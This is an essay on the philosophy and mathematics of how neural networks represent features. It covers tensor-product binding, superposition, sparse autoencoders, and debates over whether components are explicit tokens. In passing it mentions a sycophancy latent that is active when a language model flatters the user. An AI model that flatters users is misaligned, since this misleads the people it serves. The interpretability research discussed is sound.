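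The role vectors don't have to be orthogonal. Suppose "patient" is (0.6, 0.8) instead, so that it overlaps with "agent". Multiplying the new matrix by "agent" gives (1, 0.6), which is "dog" with some "cat" mixed in. Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion, and shows that for role vectors of equal length its relative size is the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.6. But multiplying by (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to "patient", gives exactly (1, 0), the vector for "dog". The information was therefore in the matrix, and the intrusion came from reading it with the wrong weights.

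Smolensky's guarantee helps less with features in superposition. It requires linearly independent directions, which the full set of features can't have when there are more features than dimensions. The guarantee can still cover the few features active at one moment, but the right reading vector then depends on which features are active, and the network needs some way to determine that.

Binding has other limits. The sum of the bindings for "the dog chases the cat" and "the fox chases the hen" is the same as the sum for "the dog chases the hen" and "the fox chases the cat". Smolensky describes this confusion with pairs of letters, where "ab" and "cd" together look like "ad" and "cb". More specific roles, such as "agent whose patient is the cat", can avoid it, but they produce other confusions when the same filler occurs several times in the same context.

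Repetition is a problem specifically for the claim that a sum contains tokens of its components. If two dogs are agents, the sum contains the binding "dog as agent" twice, which is the same as containing it once at double strength. Smolensky notes that a binding unit's activity can then count the items, so their number is preserved as an intensity. If "dog" is printed twice on a page, a reader can point to each token or cross it out separately, but it's hard to see what would correspond to those two tokens in an activity of 2.

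The full scheme also requires many binding units. Their number is the length of the filler vector times the length of the role vector, so fillers and roles with 1,000 numbers each would need a million units. Several of the older models that Smolensky reviews keep only some of the binding units. A language model, whose activation vector has a fixed length, would presumably need a more compact scheme too.

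### One matrix, many sums

The matrix in the example has another description. Bind "dog plus cat" to "agent plus patient", bind "dog minus cat" to "agent minus patient", and take half of each:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every binding unit has the same activity whether or not the description includes a creature called "dog minus cat", although nobody would think the sentence is about such a creature. There are infinitely many other descriptions, because one can take any two orthogonal directions of length 1, bind each to itself, and add the results. The same kind of rearrangement is possible for any sum of two bindings with independent fillers and independent roles, not only for the identity matrix.

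A preference for sparse descriptions can't decide between the two descriptions from this state alone. Both use two components, and if we measure strength along directions of length 1, as a sparse autoencoder does, each component has a strength of 1, so the autoencoder's penalty would be 2 for both. Other sentences can distinguish them. "The dog runs" takes one component in the ordinary description ("dog as agent") and four in the one built from sums and differences. It is a mathematical question when such evidence is enough to single out one description.

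One might instead look for the components in separate units. In the example, "dog as agent" has the top-left unit to itself and "cat as patient" has the bottom-right one, so they are tokens in different places. Smolensky calls this a purely local representation and treats it as a special case of his scheme. NETtalk's input layer is a real example. It has seven pools of units, one for each position in a string of letters, and each pool has a separate unit for each letter, so the letters are about as distinct as they are in print. But if the filler and role vectors are spread over all their units, each binding uses every binding unit and the tokens no longer have their own places.

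This, like the change of axes described earlier, may not change what the network does. Smolensky says the local and distributed versions of a linear network behave identically, apart from the effects of damage and learning, but that nonlinear units break the equivalence.

Nonlinearity also matters for choosing between descriptions, because a linear operation responds to a sum by adding up its responses to the parts, however one divides the sum. A single matrix multiplication can turn "the dog chases the cat" into "the cat chases the dog". One can describe this as moving the dog and the cat into each other's roles, or as leaving the "dog plus cat" component alone and reversing the sign of the "dog minus cat" component. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing in the operation favours either.

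We can add a unit that switches on only if the reading for "dog as agent" is above 0.5. It is on whenever the dog does the chasing, whatever the dog chases. One could still predict the unit's state from sums and differences, but only by combining four readings every time. The physical state alone does not determine which description to use, but the state together with a unit like this gives a good reason to prefer the one that includes "dog as agent".

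### Fodor and McLaughlin's objection

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) argue that components of Smolensky's kind are not real constituents. Their argument concerns systematicity, the fact that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn had explained this by supposing that thoughts are built like sentences, and that the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement.

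Eric Lormand, in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, explains that the classical view takes "part" literally. The words of a written sentence are spatial parts of it, and the words of a spoken sentence are temporal parts. One can't write "the dog chases the cat" without writing "dog". For Fodor and McLaughlin, a classical constituent must likewise have a token whenever the whole does. They argue that the components of a sum need not meet this condition, because a network can be in the state for the whole sentence without ever being in the state for "dog as agent". On their view, a component that has no token can't cause anything, so it can't explain why thought is systematic.

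Whether a sum's components have tokens depends on what a token requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* uses a standard formulation, in which a representation has a token when some mental event instantiates it. The sum contains no token of "dog as agent" if instantiating it means having exactly the pattern for "dog as agent" and no other activity, but it does contain one if instantiating it means having a pattern from which the network reads "dog" in the agent role.

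Fodor and McLaughlin's picture fits a bank balance. If someone pays in £10 and then £20, the balance is £30 and the two payments are no longer separate things in the account. The balance doesn't show whether it came from 10 and 20 or from 15 and 15. A matrix of bindings is different, because anyone who knows the role vectors can recover the right fillers. It is more like an account that holds dollars and euros, whose owner can withdraw either. But the role vectors have to be specified separately, because the total alone doesn't determine them, as the identity matrix shows. Fodor and McLaughlin are therefore right that a sum does not guarantee tokens of its components, but they haven't shown that the components never have tokens.

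The step from claims about tokens to claims about causes is weaker. If a later unit responds to "dog as agent", then changing that component changes what the unit does. Hadley holds that constituents can be causally effective in both classical systems and neural networks. People accept that printed words have effects even though they act through ink, so the fact that a component acts through the activities of units doesn't show that it has no effects. A better objection is that when the readers are linear, the effect can be credited equally to other components. Anyone who claims that particular components are causes must therefore show that the network has readers suited to that set of components in particular.

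Fodor and McLaughlin also argue that building a systematic network isn't enough, because a good theory has to explain why systematicity holds as a matter of law. Hadley rejects this requirement, and points out that it would probably disqualify every other neural network that seemed to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The classical view doesn't seem to meet it either. One could write a program that stores sentences as strings of words but rejects every string in which the girl loves someone. Its representations would have classical constituents, but the program would not be systematic.

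### Smolensky's reply and van Gelder's distinction

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997) summarises Smolensky's position as follows. Mental representations are vectors of unit activity that encode classical trees (branching diagrams of a sentence's structure). The units cause the results, and the trees explain why the results are systematic. Fodor concluded that this solution still didn't work. In *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, McLaughlin (1997) said he had room to answer only part of Smolensky's sixty-seven-page reply.

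Smolensky's 1990 paper already treats an operation such as removing the first item from a list as a mathematical relation between two patterns. The network doesn't have to carry out the operation as a series of steps on separate symbols. In the example, one multiplication exchanges the roles of "dog" and "cat" without extracting either, and the same multiplication works for any two fillers. Explaining why it works for all of them requires mentioning fillers and roles.

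That explanation answers the charge that systematicity would be a coincidence, but it gives less support to the claim that "dog" has its own token. A theorist can use a structure to explain an operation even if nothing in the network responds to the structure's parts individually. Where later units do respond to single components, Smolensky could make the stronger claim that the components have effects of their own.

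The philosopher Tim van Gelder's distinction between two kinds of compositionality clears up much of this disagreement. A representation has *concatenative* compositionality if it contains tokens of its parts, as a string of words does. It has *functional* compositionality if general, reliable processes can build it from its parts and recover them. Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed that structured representations need concatenative compositionality. Van Gelder argued that neural networks can have functional compositionality without it, and so can have structured representations without being classical systems.

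The words of a sentence can sometimes be recovered from a code that contains no tokens of them. Suppose "dog" is 1 and "cat" is 3, and a sentence is encoded as 2 to the power of its agent times 3 to the power of its patient. "The dog chases the cat" is then 2 × 27 = 54, and "the cat chases the dog" is 8 × 3 = 24. The numeral 54 contains no token of "dog", but anyone can recover the words by dividing repeatedly by 2 and by 3. Every number has only one prime factorisation, so this code does not have the ambiguity that affects the identity matrix.

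Smolensky's tensor products have functional compositionality, so symbols don't have to be concatenated to carry structure. But functional compositionality doesn't establish explicitness, because the number code has it too. If a machine used 54 only in a lookup table and never factorised it, the dog would be at best potentially explicit, in Dennett's sense. With more roles and words, the numbers also become enormous and extracting a word takes more and more steps, which fails Kirsh's requirement that reading be quick. In a tensor product, unbinding a role takes one matrix multiplication. The components of a sum are therefore better candidates for explicit representation than the factors of 54, provided that the network actually reads them.

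Memmi, in *Connectionist Representations*, thinks that distributed representations are powerful because they allow a functional interpretation of structure, but still inadequate because they are implicit. Van Gelder's argument did not settle the wider dispute either. *On being systematically connectionist*, which he wrote with Lars Niklasson in 1994, reports that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that networks could explain systematicity in a non-classical way.

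McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, still presents the challenge as a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of thought, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they aren't an alternative to one. The second outcome wouldn't be a problem if the question were only whether features are explicit, because the network would then have explicit tokens, built out of units.

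### Words cut into strips

Sparse autoencoders have revived a simple argument that activation vectors have parts. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector by adding up latents, so, the argument goes, the vector is made of those latents. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that this doesn't follow, at least if the parts are supposed to be parts of a meaning.

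He argues against what he calls the feature composition view, on which a language model represents the meaning of "king", for example, as a combination of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". He prefers a form of holism, on which a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models lend some support to this view because their vectors for words with similar meanings lie close together.

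Suppose, he says, that someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten equal vertical strips. Many of the strips will be duplicates, and one can rebuild many different words from the same stock. Words that share a strip have something in common, but the similarity comes from the font, the layout and the position of the cuts, so nobody would learn anything from it about what the words mean.

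This is a convincing argument against inferring parts from reconstruction alone. It also shows that physical distinctness is not enough for explicitness, whether or not it is necessary. Each strip is a separate piece of paper that can be moved on its own, so the strips are the sort of discrete objects that O'Brien and Opie ask for. But they have no interpretation, and no reader uses them individually.

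Grindrod accepts that people can often interpret latents, an important difference from the strips that gives the feature composition view some support. But he thinks that latents don't look much like the ingredients of word meanings. Using the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published, he looked up "growing" in a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick*, where Ishmael finds himself growing grim about the mouth. Four latents contributed noticeably. Their labels were roughly forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. The first was at about 45% of its maximum activity and the others were between 8% and 15%. So the latents mostly identified "growing" as a form of "grow", which explains little about its meaning, even though Grindrod had picked this example because it was unusually clean.

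He also took a random sample of 25 latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Some were for references to salt, roofing materials, sports injuries and pilots' credentials. A variant called a Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested groups of latents to encourage some of them to be general, did only a little better in another sample of 25. Its most general group had a latent for the verb "to be", but also one for error handling in a particular kind of computer code. The samples are small and a language model wrote the labels, so they don't show what most latents are like, but they make it hard to believe that autoencoders have found a short list of basic meanings.

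The sparsity penalty is partly responsible. Sparsity is, as Grindrod puts it, an imperfect proxy for meaning. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for women's names in general and another for "Lily". Both would be active whenever "Lily" appears, which incurs a larger penalty than one active latent, so training may replace the general latent with one for women's names other than "Lily". Researchers call this feature absorption.

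None of this counts strongly against explicitness, because an explicit token doesn't have to stand for a basic meaning. "Bachelor" is one word on a page whether or not its meaning breaks down into "unmarried" and "man". Similarly, a latent for pilots' credentials could be a token of a complicated concept. Grindrod treats features as meaningful units on a par with words, and the only difference he sees is that the model has no stored vector for each feature.

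Grindrod also raises a difficulty that Fodor found in definitions of words. If the meaning of "red" includes "colour", then taking "colour" away must leave something, and it's hard to say what. Vectors make this worse because one can remove half of a component, and it's unclear what "king" would mean with half as much "royal". Grindrod doesn't offer an answer. The strength of a component may represent confidence or prominence, in which case half of "royal" would make sense even though nobody is half royal. If there is no such interpretation, then some changes to the vector don't change what it represents.

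### How many features are there?

Grindrod's holism is compatible with the discovery of features only if the features are countable. He wants to describe meaning as a network whose nodes are words and features, linked by similarity. But features are directions, and between any two directions there is always another, so if every direction counted as a feature, the nodes could not be listed.

He answers that meaning isn't continuous in this way, whatever the format looks like. Nobody should expect to find a third meaningful feature exactly halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". In one published map of features, Helen Keller and Jane Goodall lie close together, and he doesn't think that another feature sits between them. He allows that some meanings may be continuous, such as how tall a person has to be to count as tall. (What he needs is really discreteness, since an infinite list can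 still be countable.)

The intuition is plausible, but a direction halfway between two features has a meaning if the network represents combinations by adding. In the plane from earlier, a vector halfway between "dog" and "French" is what the network would produce for a French dog, with both features equally strong. A text about salt and air conditioning could likewise put the activation vector halfway between those features. So the claim has to be that the halfway direction has no meaning beyond the combination, and that "salt" is not itself a combination. Defending this claim requires a way to tell basic directions from combinations, which intuitions about English words can't provide. The sums and differences in the identity matrix raise the same problem.

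Countability also doesn't guarantee a determinate set of tokens, since two people could each have a countable list of features and disagree about every item.

### The case for recurring parts

Recurrence alone isn't enough to show that something is a part. A strip of a printed word, such as the left edge of a "d", recurs in many words, but it doesn't make the same contribution each time. It has nothing to do with what "dog" and "door" lead a reader to think. If a component makes the same difference in many contexts, including ones that are new to the network, then treating it as a part explains what would otherwise be a series of coincidences. This seems the best reason to think that the components of a sum are present in it.

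Word vectors provided some early evidence. Grindrod recalls the well-known 2013 finding that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The same kind of shift works for pairs such as "uncle" and "aunt". Klindt and colleagues give a similar example from an image network. They took its vector for an elephant, added its vector for a pink ball and subtracted its vector for an ordinary ball. The result was close to the network's vector for a pink elephant, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 would mean the same direction). They conclude that the network has a direction for "pink" that is independent of context. One example can't establish that, but it would be surprising if a direction that was only an accident of how the network represents balls also worked on an elephant.

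They also argue mathematically that a network trained to classify objects can recover the variables behind its data up to a linear transformation. This leaves open the same choice as before, because a linear transformation can turn "dog" and "cat" into "dog plus cat" and "dog minus cat". They rely on sparsity to narrow the choice. They also assume that the data really come from a definite set of underlying variables, which they describe as a somewhat controversial assumption.

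If features add exactly, their sum doesn't record which property belongs to which object. For example, if "pink" always adds the same vector, a picture of an elephant with a pink ball and a picture of a pink elephant with a ball both become "elephant" plus "ball" plus "pink", and the network can't distinguish them. So either the network confuses the two pictures, or the vectors don't add exactly and the remainder holds some information about what is pink. The more exactly the components recur, the more the network needs something like Smolensky's roles to bind each property to its object.

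There is some evidence that language models have such a mechanism. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes work by Feng and colleagues on models that had read short descriptions of people and where they lived. The researchers trained probes to detect names, countries, and which name went with which country. They could then read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Vectors that belong together share their values in a particular part of the activation space, called a binding subspace. This serves a similar purpose to a tensor product, though it isn't one, and the vectors for "Greg" and "Italy" remain usable in other combinations. The method covers only a few prepared kinds of sentence, so it doesn't show that models represent all relations this way.

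Recurrence can also be messier than in these examples. One latent in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet is active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, which suggests that it stands for the bridge and not for a string of letters. But as Chalmers notes, other bridges can activate it too. The argument that components are parts of the sum also requires a component to have the same effects in different contexts, which researchers can test only by changing the component.

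### From concepts to propositions

Chalmers is concerned with propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. A proposition can be true or false, unlike a concept on its own, such as "hot" or "bridge". He thinks many of the latents researchers have found may correspond to concepts. Some correspond to other things. For example, a latent for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters the user, might track a disposition of the model. A person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept.

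A few latents may correspond to whole propositions. Chalmers mentions one that seems to encode that a piece of code is unsafe. But he rules out a latent for every proposition, and a simple count supports this. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, one can form 100 million sentences of the form "the dog chases the cat". A model that can represent any of them must be combining a smaller stock of parts.

Knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't always enough to know what it represents or what it will do. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the complete proposition isn't enough, because a system would act very differently depending on whether it believed that an earthquake had happened, aimed to bring one about, or merely supposed it for the sake of argument. Smolensky's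 scheme could in principle represent these attitudes, since it allows a whole bound structure to fill a further role, such as "believed" or "wanted". Chalmers says it isn't obvious that sparse autoencoders find attitudes such as goals, though he doesn't rule it out.

Even if "dog" has a distinct token in an activation vector, the belief that the dog chased the cat may not have one. The belief may require several tokens in the right relation, and something has to mark the combination as believed. The relation might be another readable component, as the work on binding subspaces suggests, or the network's later processing might supply it without a token.

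Chalmers calls stored beliefs, like Henry's belief about his keys, dispositional attitudes. He says that a neural network would encode them in its weights, whereas its activations would encode only occurrent attitudes, the ones active at a particular time.

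## Mathematical results on separating overlapping directions

In the plane, the dot product for "plural" was 1.2 in a sentence with no plural in it. Networks could make little use of features in superposition if errors of that size were unavoidable. But the errors can be much smaller in large language models, whose activation vectors have thousands of dimensions.

### How much interference to expect

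Let feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of length 1. The activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the sum of all the $a_i\mathbf{d}_i$, and reading feature $j$ with a dot product gives

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\cos\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two directions. The reading is the feature's own strength plus every other active strength times a cosine. For "plural", the cosines with "dog" and "French" are 0.8 and −0.6, so the false reading is 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

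The cosine between two random directions in 1,000 dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.032$ in size. If 20 features are active with strength 1, each adds an error of about that size to the reading of any other feature. Some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{20}\times 0.032 \approx 0.14$. The reading is therefore about 1 for an active feature and about 0 for an absent one, give or take 0.14, and a threshold at 0.5 nearly always separates the two.

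"Nearly always" may not be good enough if the network has 100,000 features. A threshold of 0.5 is about 3.5 times the typical error, and a random error exceeds that about once in 5,000 readings. About 20 of 100,000 absent features would therefore cross the threshold, as many as are actually active. In 4,000 dimensions the typical error falls to 0.07, and such mistakes practically disappear. So whether a network can separate its features depends on both how many it has and how many are active.

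These figures assume that the directions are random and that the reader is a plain dot product. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which nonlinear readers do better, with two features sharing one dimension. One feature adds 1 to the single unit's activity and the other subtracts 1. Two ReLU readers, one for positive values and one for negative, get both features right unless both are active and cancel. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, these readers account for about 95% of the variation in each. The best linear reader accounts for only half, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the next layer could read almost perfectly.

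### Room for many directions

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. It has room for far more if we allow small nonzero cosines between them, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a short proof. We make each direction by flipping a coin for every coordinate and writing $+1/\sqrt{n}$ for heads and $-1/\sqrt{n}$ for tails, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. The cosine between two such directions is the share of coordinates on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.

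For two directions to have a cosine of 0.2, their coin flips have to match 60% of the time. That happens often in ten flips but hardly ever in a thousand. The chance that two directions have a cosine larger than $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-n\mu^2/2}$, which falls exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$. The number of pairs grows only as the square of the number of directions, so we can expect to find a set of about $e^{n\mu^2/4}$ directions in which no pair has a cosine larger than $\mu$ in size. For a cosine of 0.2, this gives about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000.

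The growth is exponential, but it can start slowly. For a cosine of 0.1, the same argument guarantees only 12 directions in 1,000 dimensions, which is fewer than the 1,000 axes. In 10,000 dimensions it guarantees about 70 billion.

Small cosines between pairs of directions also don't guarantee accurate readings when many features are active. The errors from $k$ active features could all have the same sign and add up to as much as $k\mu$. With 20 active features and cosines of 0.2, the total error could be 4. Making the cosines proportional to $1/k$ is enough to keep the error below a fixed tolerance for every combination of active features, and this takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2\log m$ for $m$ features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that no linear reader can do much better. A nonlinear method that searches for the fewest features that reproduce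 the vector needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for a linear reader, but only roughly doubles them for the search.

Features that only the search can recover fail Kirsh's test of easy separability. (According to the same paper, adding a bias and an activation function to a linear reader doesn't greatly increase the number of features it can handle.) Klindt and colleagues point out that ordinary sparse autoencoders also fall short of the best possible recovery because their encoders are so simple, and that more powerful encoders recover more. But the extra features may include some that the model itself can't access, which is why Bricken and colleagues worried about more powerful algorithms.

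A network can read a feature along a different direction from the one that encodes it, so the cosine between two feature directions isn't quite the right thing to measure. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* describes an extreme construction in which the feature directions nearly coincide with one another, and so do the reading directions, yet every reading is accurate. Every feature direction contains the same large component, and the reading directions are almost orthogonal to it, so it hardly affects the readings. The construction needs long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1, a feature's reading direction has to lie close to the direction that encodes it. Still, a researcher who finds that the directions for "dog" and "wolf" have a cosine of 0.9 can't conclude from this alone that the network confuses them.

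### When one vector fits two sets of features

Some overlaps defeat every reader. Take five directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. (Small networks can learn this arrangement in training.) Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1. Direction 2 lies exactly halfway between theirs, and

$$\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_3 = 0.618\,\mathbf{d}_2.$$

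The same physical state therefore fits two sets of tokens: features 1 and 3 at full strength, or feature 2 at strength 0.618. Dot products favour feature 2, giving 0.618 for it and only 0.19 for each of the other two. The sparsity penalty also favours feature 2, because a total activity of 0.618 is less than 2. If features 1 and 3 were the active ones, both methods would give the wrong answer. No method could tell the two cases apart from the vector alone, because the vector is the same in both.

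This is a worse problem than the intrusions in Smolensky's scheme, which better weights eliminated. The network could avoid it if features 1 and 3 never occurred together, or if activity elsewhere distinguished the two cases. Otherwise there is no fact about which of the two sets of tokens this vector contains.

In 2003 the mathematicians David Donoho and Michael Elad gave a condition that excludes such collisions. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine between any two of the directions, ignoring signs. If a vector is a sum of $k$ active features and

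$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

then no other combination of $k$ or fewer features gives the same vector.

To prove this, suppose two different combinations gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most $2k$ directions that sums to zero. The direction with the largest coefficient must then be cancelled by the others. There are at most $2k-1$ of them, and each can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$ of it. So $(2k-1)\mu$ would have to be at least 1, which the condition rules out.

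In the pentagon, the largest absolute cosine is 0.809, so $k$ must be below 1.12. The guarantee therefore covers only one active feature, and the collision needed two. If the largest absolute cosine is 0.1, $k$ must be below 5.5, so the guarantee covers up to five active features.

The condition is conservative because a single bad pair of directions weakens the guarantee for all of them. Among 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the worst pair would have a cosine of about 0.2, so the guarantee would cover only two active features. Even a perfect arrangement would allow at most 16, because the largest cosine can't be less than 0.031, according to a lower limit given by Shi and colleagues and known as the Welch bound. But failing this test doesn't make a code ambiguous. The search result needs about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, which for 20 active features out of 100,000 is about 170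 times an unspecified constant. The 20 features in the earlier example therefore probably have a unique code, although a reader that takes only dot products would make about 20 false detections.

### Finding the directions themselves

Donoho and Elad's condition applies when we already know the directions and want to find which features are active. In a real model we know neither the directions nor the active features, and it is harder to show that only one dictionary fits.

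Many activation vectors together can sometimes determine the feature directions, even though a single vector can't. Suppose every vector is a sum of two features in a space of at least four dimensions. Vectors that combine "dog" and "French" all lie in one plane, and vectors that combine "dog" and "plural" all lie in another. The two planes meet in a single line, which is the "dog" direction. The vector for one French sentence about a dog lies in infinitely many planes, so we need other sentences to find the right one.

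Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer published a general theorem of this kind in 2015. As Klindt and colleagues summarise it, sparse coding can recover the hidden variables up to order and scale. The order in which we list the features is arbitrary, and so is their scale, because halving the length of a direction and doubling its strengths gives the same vectors. People usually fix the scale by setting every length to 1. Neither ambiguity affects the number of features.

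Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a newer theorem that also compares dictionaries of different sizes. They make three main assumptions:

- Every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features, with no negative strengths.
- No combination of $2K$ or fewer directions comes close to cancelling out.
- Every set of $K$ features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely.

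Under these assumptions, no alternative dictionary that also meets the no-cancelling condition can describe every vector with fewer than $K$ features at a time. An alternative with fewer directions in total needs at least $2K$ of them for some vectors. An alternative with the same total number of directions and the same maximum of $K$ at a time is the original in a different order, once we set all the lengths to 1.

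In the earlier example, the vector for one sentence could be described using either "dog" and "cat" or their sum and difference. The theorem gives conditions under which only one of these descriptions would fit the vectors for all the sentences.

But the theorem doesn't rule out the "French dog" latent, which was the original difficulty with autoencoders. A dictionary that contains "dog", "French" and "French dog" violates the no-cancelling condition, because the third direction is a sum of the other two. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this dictionary, and an autoencoder can still learn it. Shi and colleagues also report an analysis by Cui and colleagues, which found that the best autoencoder solutions recover the true features only under very strict sparsity conditions.

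The assumption about inputs is also strong. With 100,000 features and 20 active at a time, there are more than $10^{81}$ possible sets of active features, and no collection of texts could include them all. Weaker assumptions may be enough in practice, but some variety is necessary. If "dog" and "French" always occurred together, with their strengths in a fixed proportion, no amount of data could separate them.

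In an intermediate case, one feature never occurs without another. Suppose "poodle" is active only when "dog" is. We could subtract a little of the "dog" direction from the "poodle" direction and compensate by raising the strength of "dog" whenever "poodle" is active, which would leave every activation vector unchanged. Peng and colleagues note that each feature would still be active on exactly the same inputs, but the "poodle" direction and the strength of "dog" would not be unique. A network might therefore have a definite number of features even if some of them have no unique direction.

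Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to contain every feature still comes close to the most common ones if it has nearly the lowest possible error and the right limit on how many latents can be active together. "Common" here means more frequent than some constant, which the theorem doesn't give, times the combined frequency of the features that don't fit. This is encouraging if the worry is that the answer depends on dictionary size, although actual dictionaries often contain different features.

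All of these theorems assume that a sparse dictionary exists. They don't show that a language model's activations come from one, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption. The theorem about image networks that Klindt and colleagues use doesn't support that assumption either, because it requires the network to have as many dimensions as there are variables, which rules out superposition.

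### Changing the axes

The theorems determine directions, not units. Elhage and colleagues' observation about changing the axes helps to show how much of the geometry is a fact about the network. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If $R$ is any rotation, then

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WR^{T})(R\mathbf{x}),$$

so the output stays the same if the weights rotate with the activation vectors. For example, we could turn the "dog" direction onto the axis of unit 1 and the "French" direction onto the axis of unit 2. The vector (1.2, 3.4) becomes (3, 2), and the weights that read "dog" change from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0). The reading is 3 in both versions. "Dog" and "French" used to share both units and now have one each, so if distinct tokens must be in different places, we have made them distinct without changing anything the network does.

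In a purely linear stage, we could stretch the space along one axis and undo this in the weights without changing the network's behavior. Unlike a rotation, a stretch changes the angles between directions, so the largest cosine, $\mu$, depends partly on our choice of coordinates. A sparse autoencoder measures errors and activities using lengths in those coordinates, so it could find different dictionaries in two networks that behave identically. Many language models rescale each vector according to its length, and in those models a stretch can change behavior. The collision in the pentagon occurs in any coordinates, because if $\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_3$ lies along $\mathbf{d}_2$, it still does after any linear transformation. No choice of coordinates can therefore separate the two cases.

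A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom. Suppose only "French" is active, with strength 2. The activation vector in the original axes is (−1.2, 1.6), and ReLU turns it into (0, 1.6). The dot product for "French" falls from 2 to 1.28, and the one for "dog" rises from 0 to 0.96. In the rotated axes the vector is (0, 2), and ReLU does not change it. The two versions no longer compute the same thing, so it matters which features lie along the units' axes.

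We can still reorder the units, or rescale them by positive amounts, if we adjust the weights to match. The dictionary theorems leave the same freedom, but it applies to the feature directions singled out by sparsity rather than the unit axes singled out by ReLU. In superposition, there are more feature directions than units.

### Should other inputs matter?

If sparsity determines the directions only over many inputs, then the number of tokens in a vector seems to depend on vectors the network produces at other times. This looks odd, since we can count the words on one page without reading other pages.

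A further objection to such dependence is that physically identical vectors could contain different tokens. Suppose two networks both have the activation vector (1.2, 3.4), but "dog" and "French" often occur separately in one network and always occur together in this proportion in the other. If the sparse dictionary determines the tokens, the vector contains two tokens in the first network and a single "French dog" token in the second. O'Brien and Opie could not accept this, because they want to identify explicit representations by examining the vehicle alone.

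But printed marks can work in the same way. Spanish dictionaries used to treat "ll" as one letter, while English ones treat it as two, so the number of letters in the same marks depends on the rest of the alphabet. O'Brien and Opie already hold that the content of a pattern depends on its place among all the patterns the network can produce. If those other patterns help determine what a vector means, it is hard to see why they can't also help determine how many meaningful parts it has.

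I think the number of tokens can acceptably depend on what the network can do, but it is much less acceptable for it to depend on how often the network does it. Suppose that from tomorrow a model receives only texts about French dogs. Its weights still determine how it would respond to an English text about a dog, so its "dog" and "French" tokens shouldn't merge. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues depends only on which activation vectors are possible. Their result about small dictionaries depends on frequencies, so if we used it to count tokens, a researcher could change the number by choosing different texts.

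Needing many inputs to discover the tokens also doesn't mean that the tokens depend on those inputs to exist. Someone deciphering an unknown script may need hundreds of pages to work out where one sign ends and the next begins, but the signs were already there. However, the signs also had readers, and sparsity alone doesn't guarantee that anything reads the tokens.

### Computing with features in superposition

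Networks also have to combine the features they read. To write "chien", a model might need to detect that "dog" and "French" are both active. A single ReLU unit can do this for features that are either 0 or 1, by adding the two readings and subtracting 1. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so a separate unit for each pair would require hundreds of units per feature.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way to share units between pairs of features. They connect each unit to a random subset of the features and set its bias so that it responds when at least two of them are active. To compute whether "dog" and "French" are both active, the network averages all the units connected to both. Other pairs also activate some of these units, but this is rare if few features are active, so the average stays close to the right answer.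 When the input features are in superposition, the number of units grows roughly as the square root of the number of features, rather than as its square.

The result describes how the required width grows with the number of features, and the savings may not appear at realistic sizes. When the inputs are not in superposition, the formula for the width contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million features. Allowing an error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100. Taken literally, the formula then requires 2.5 trillion units, while giving every pair of features its own unit would require only half a trillion.

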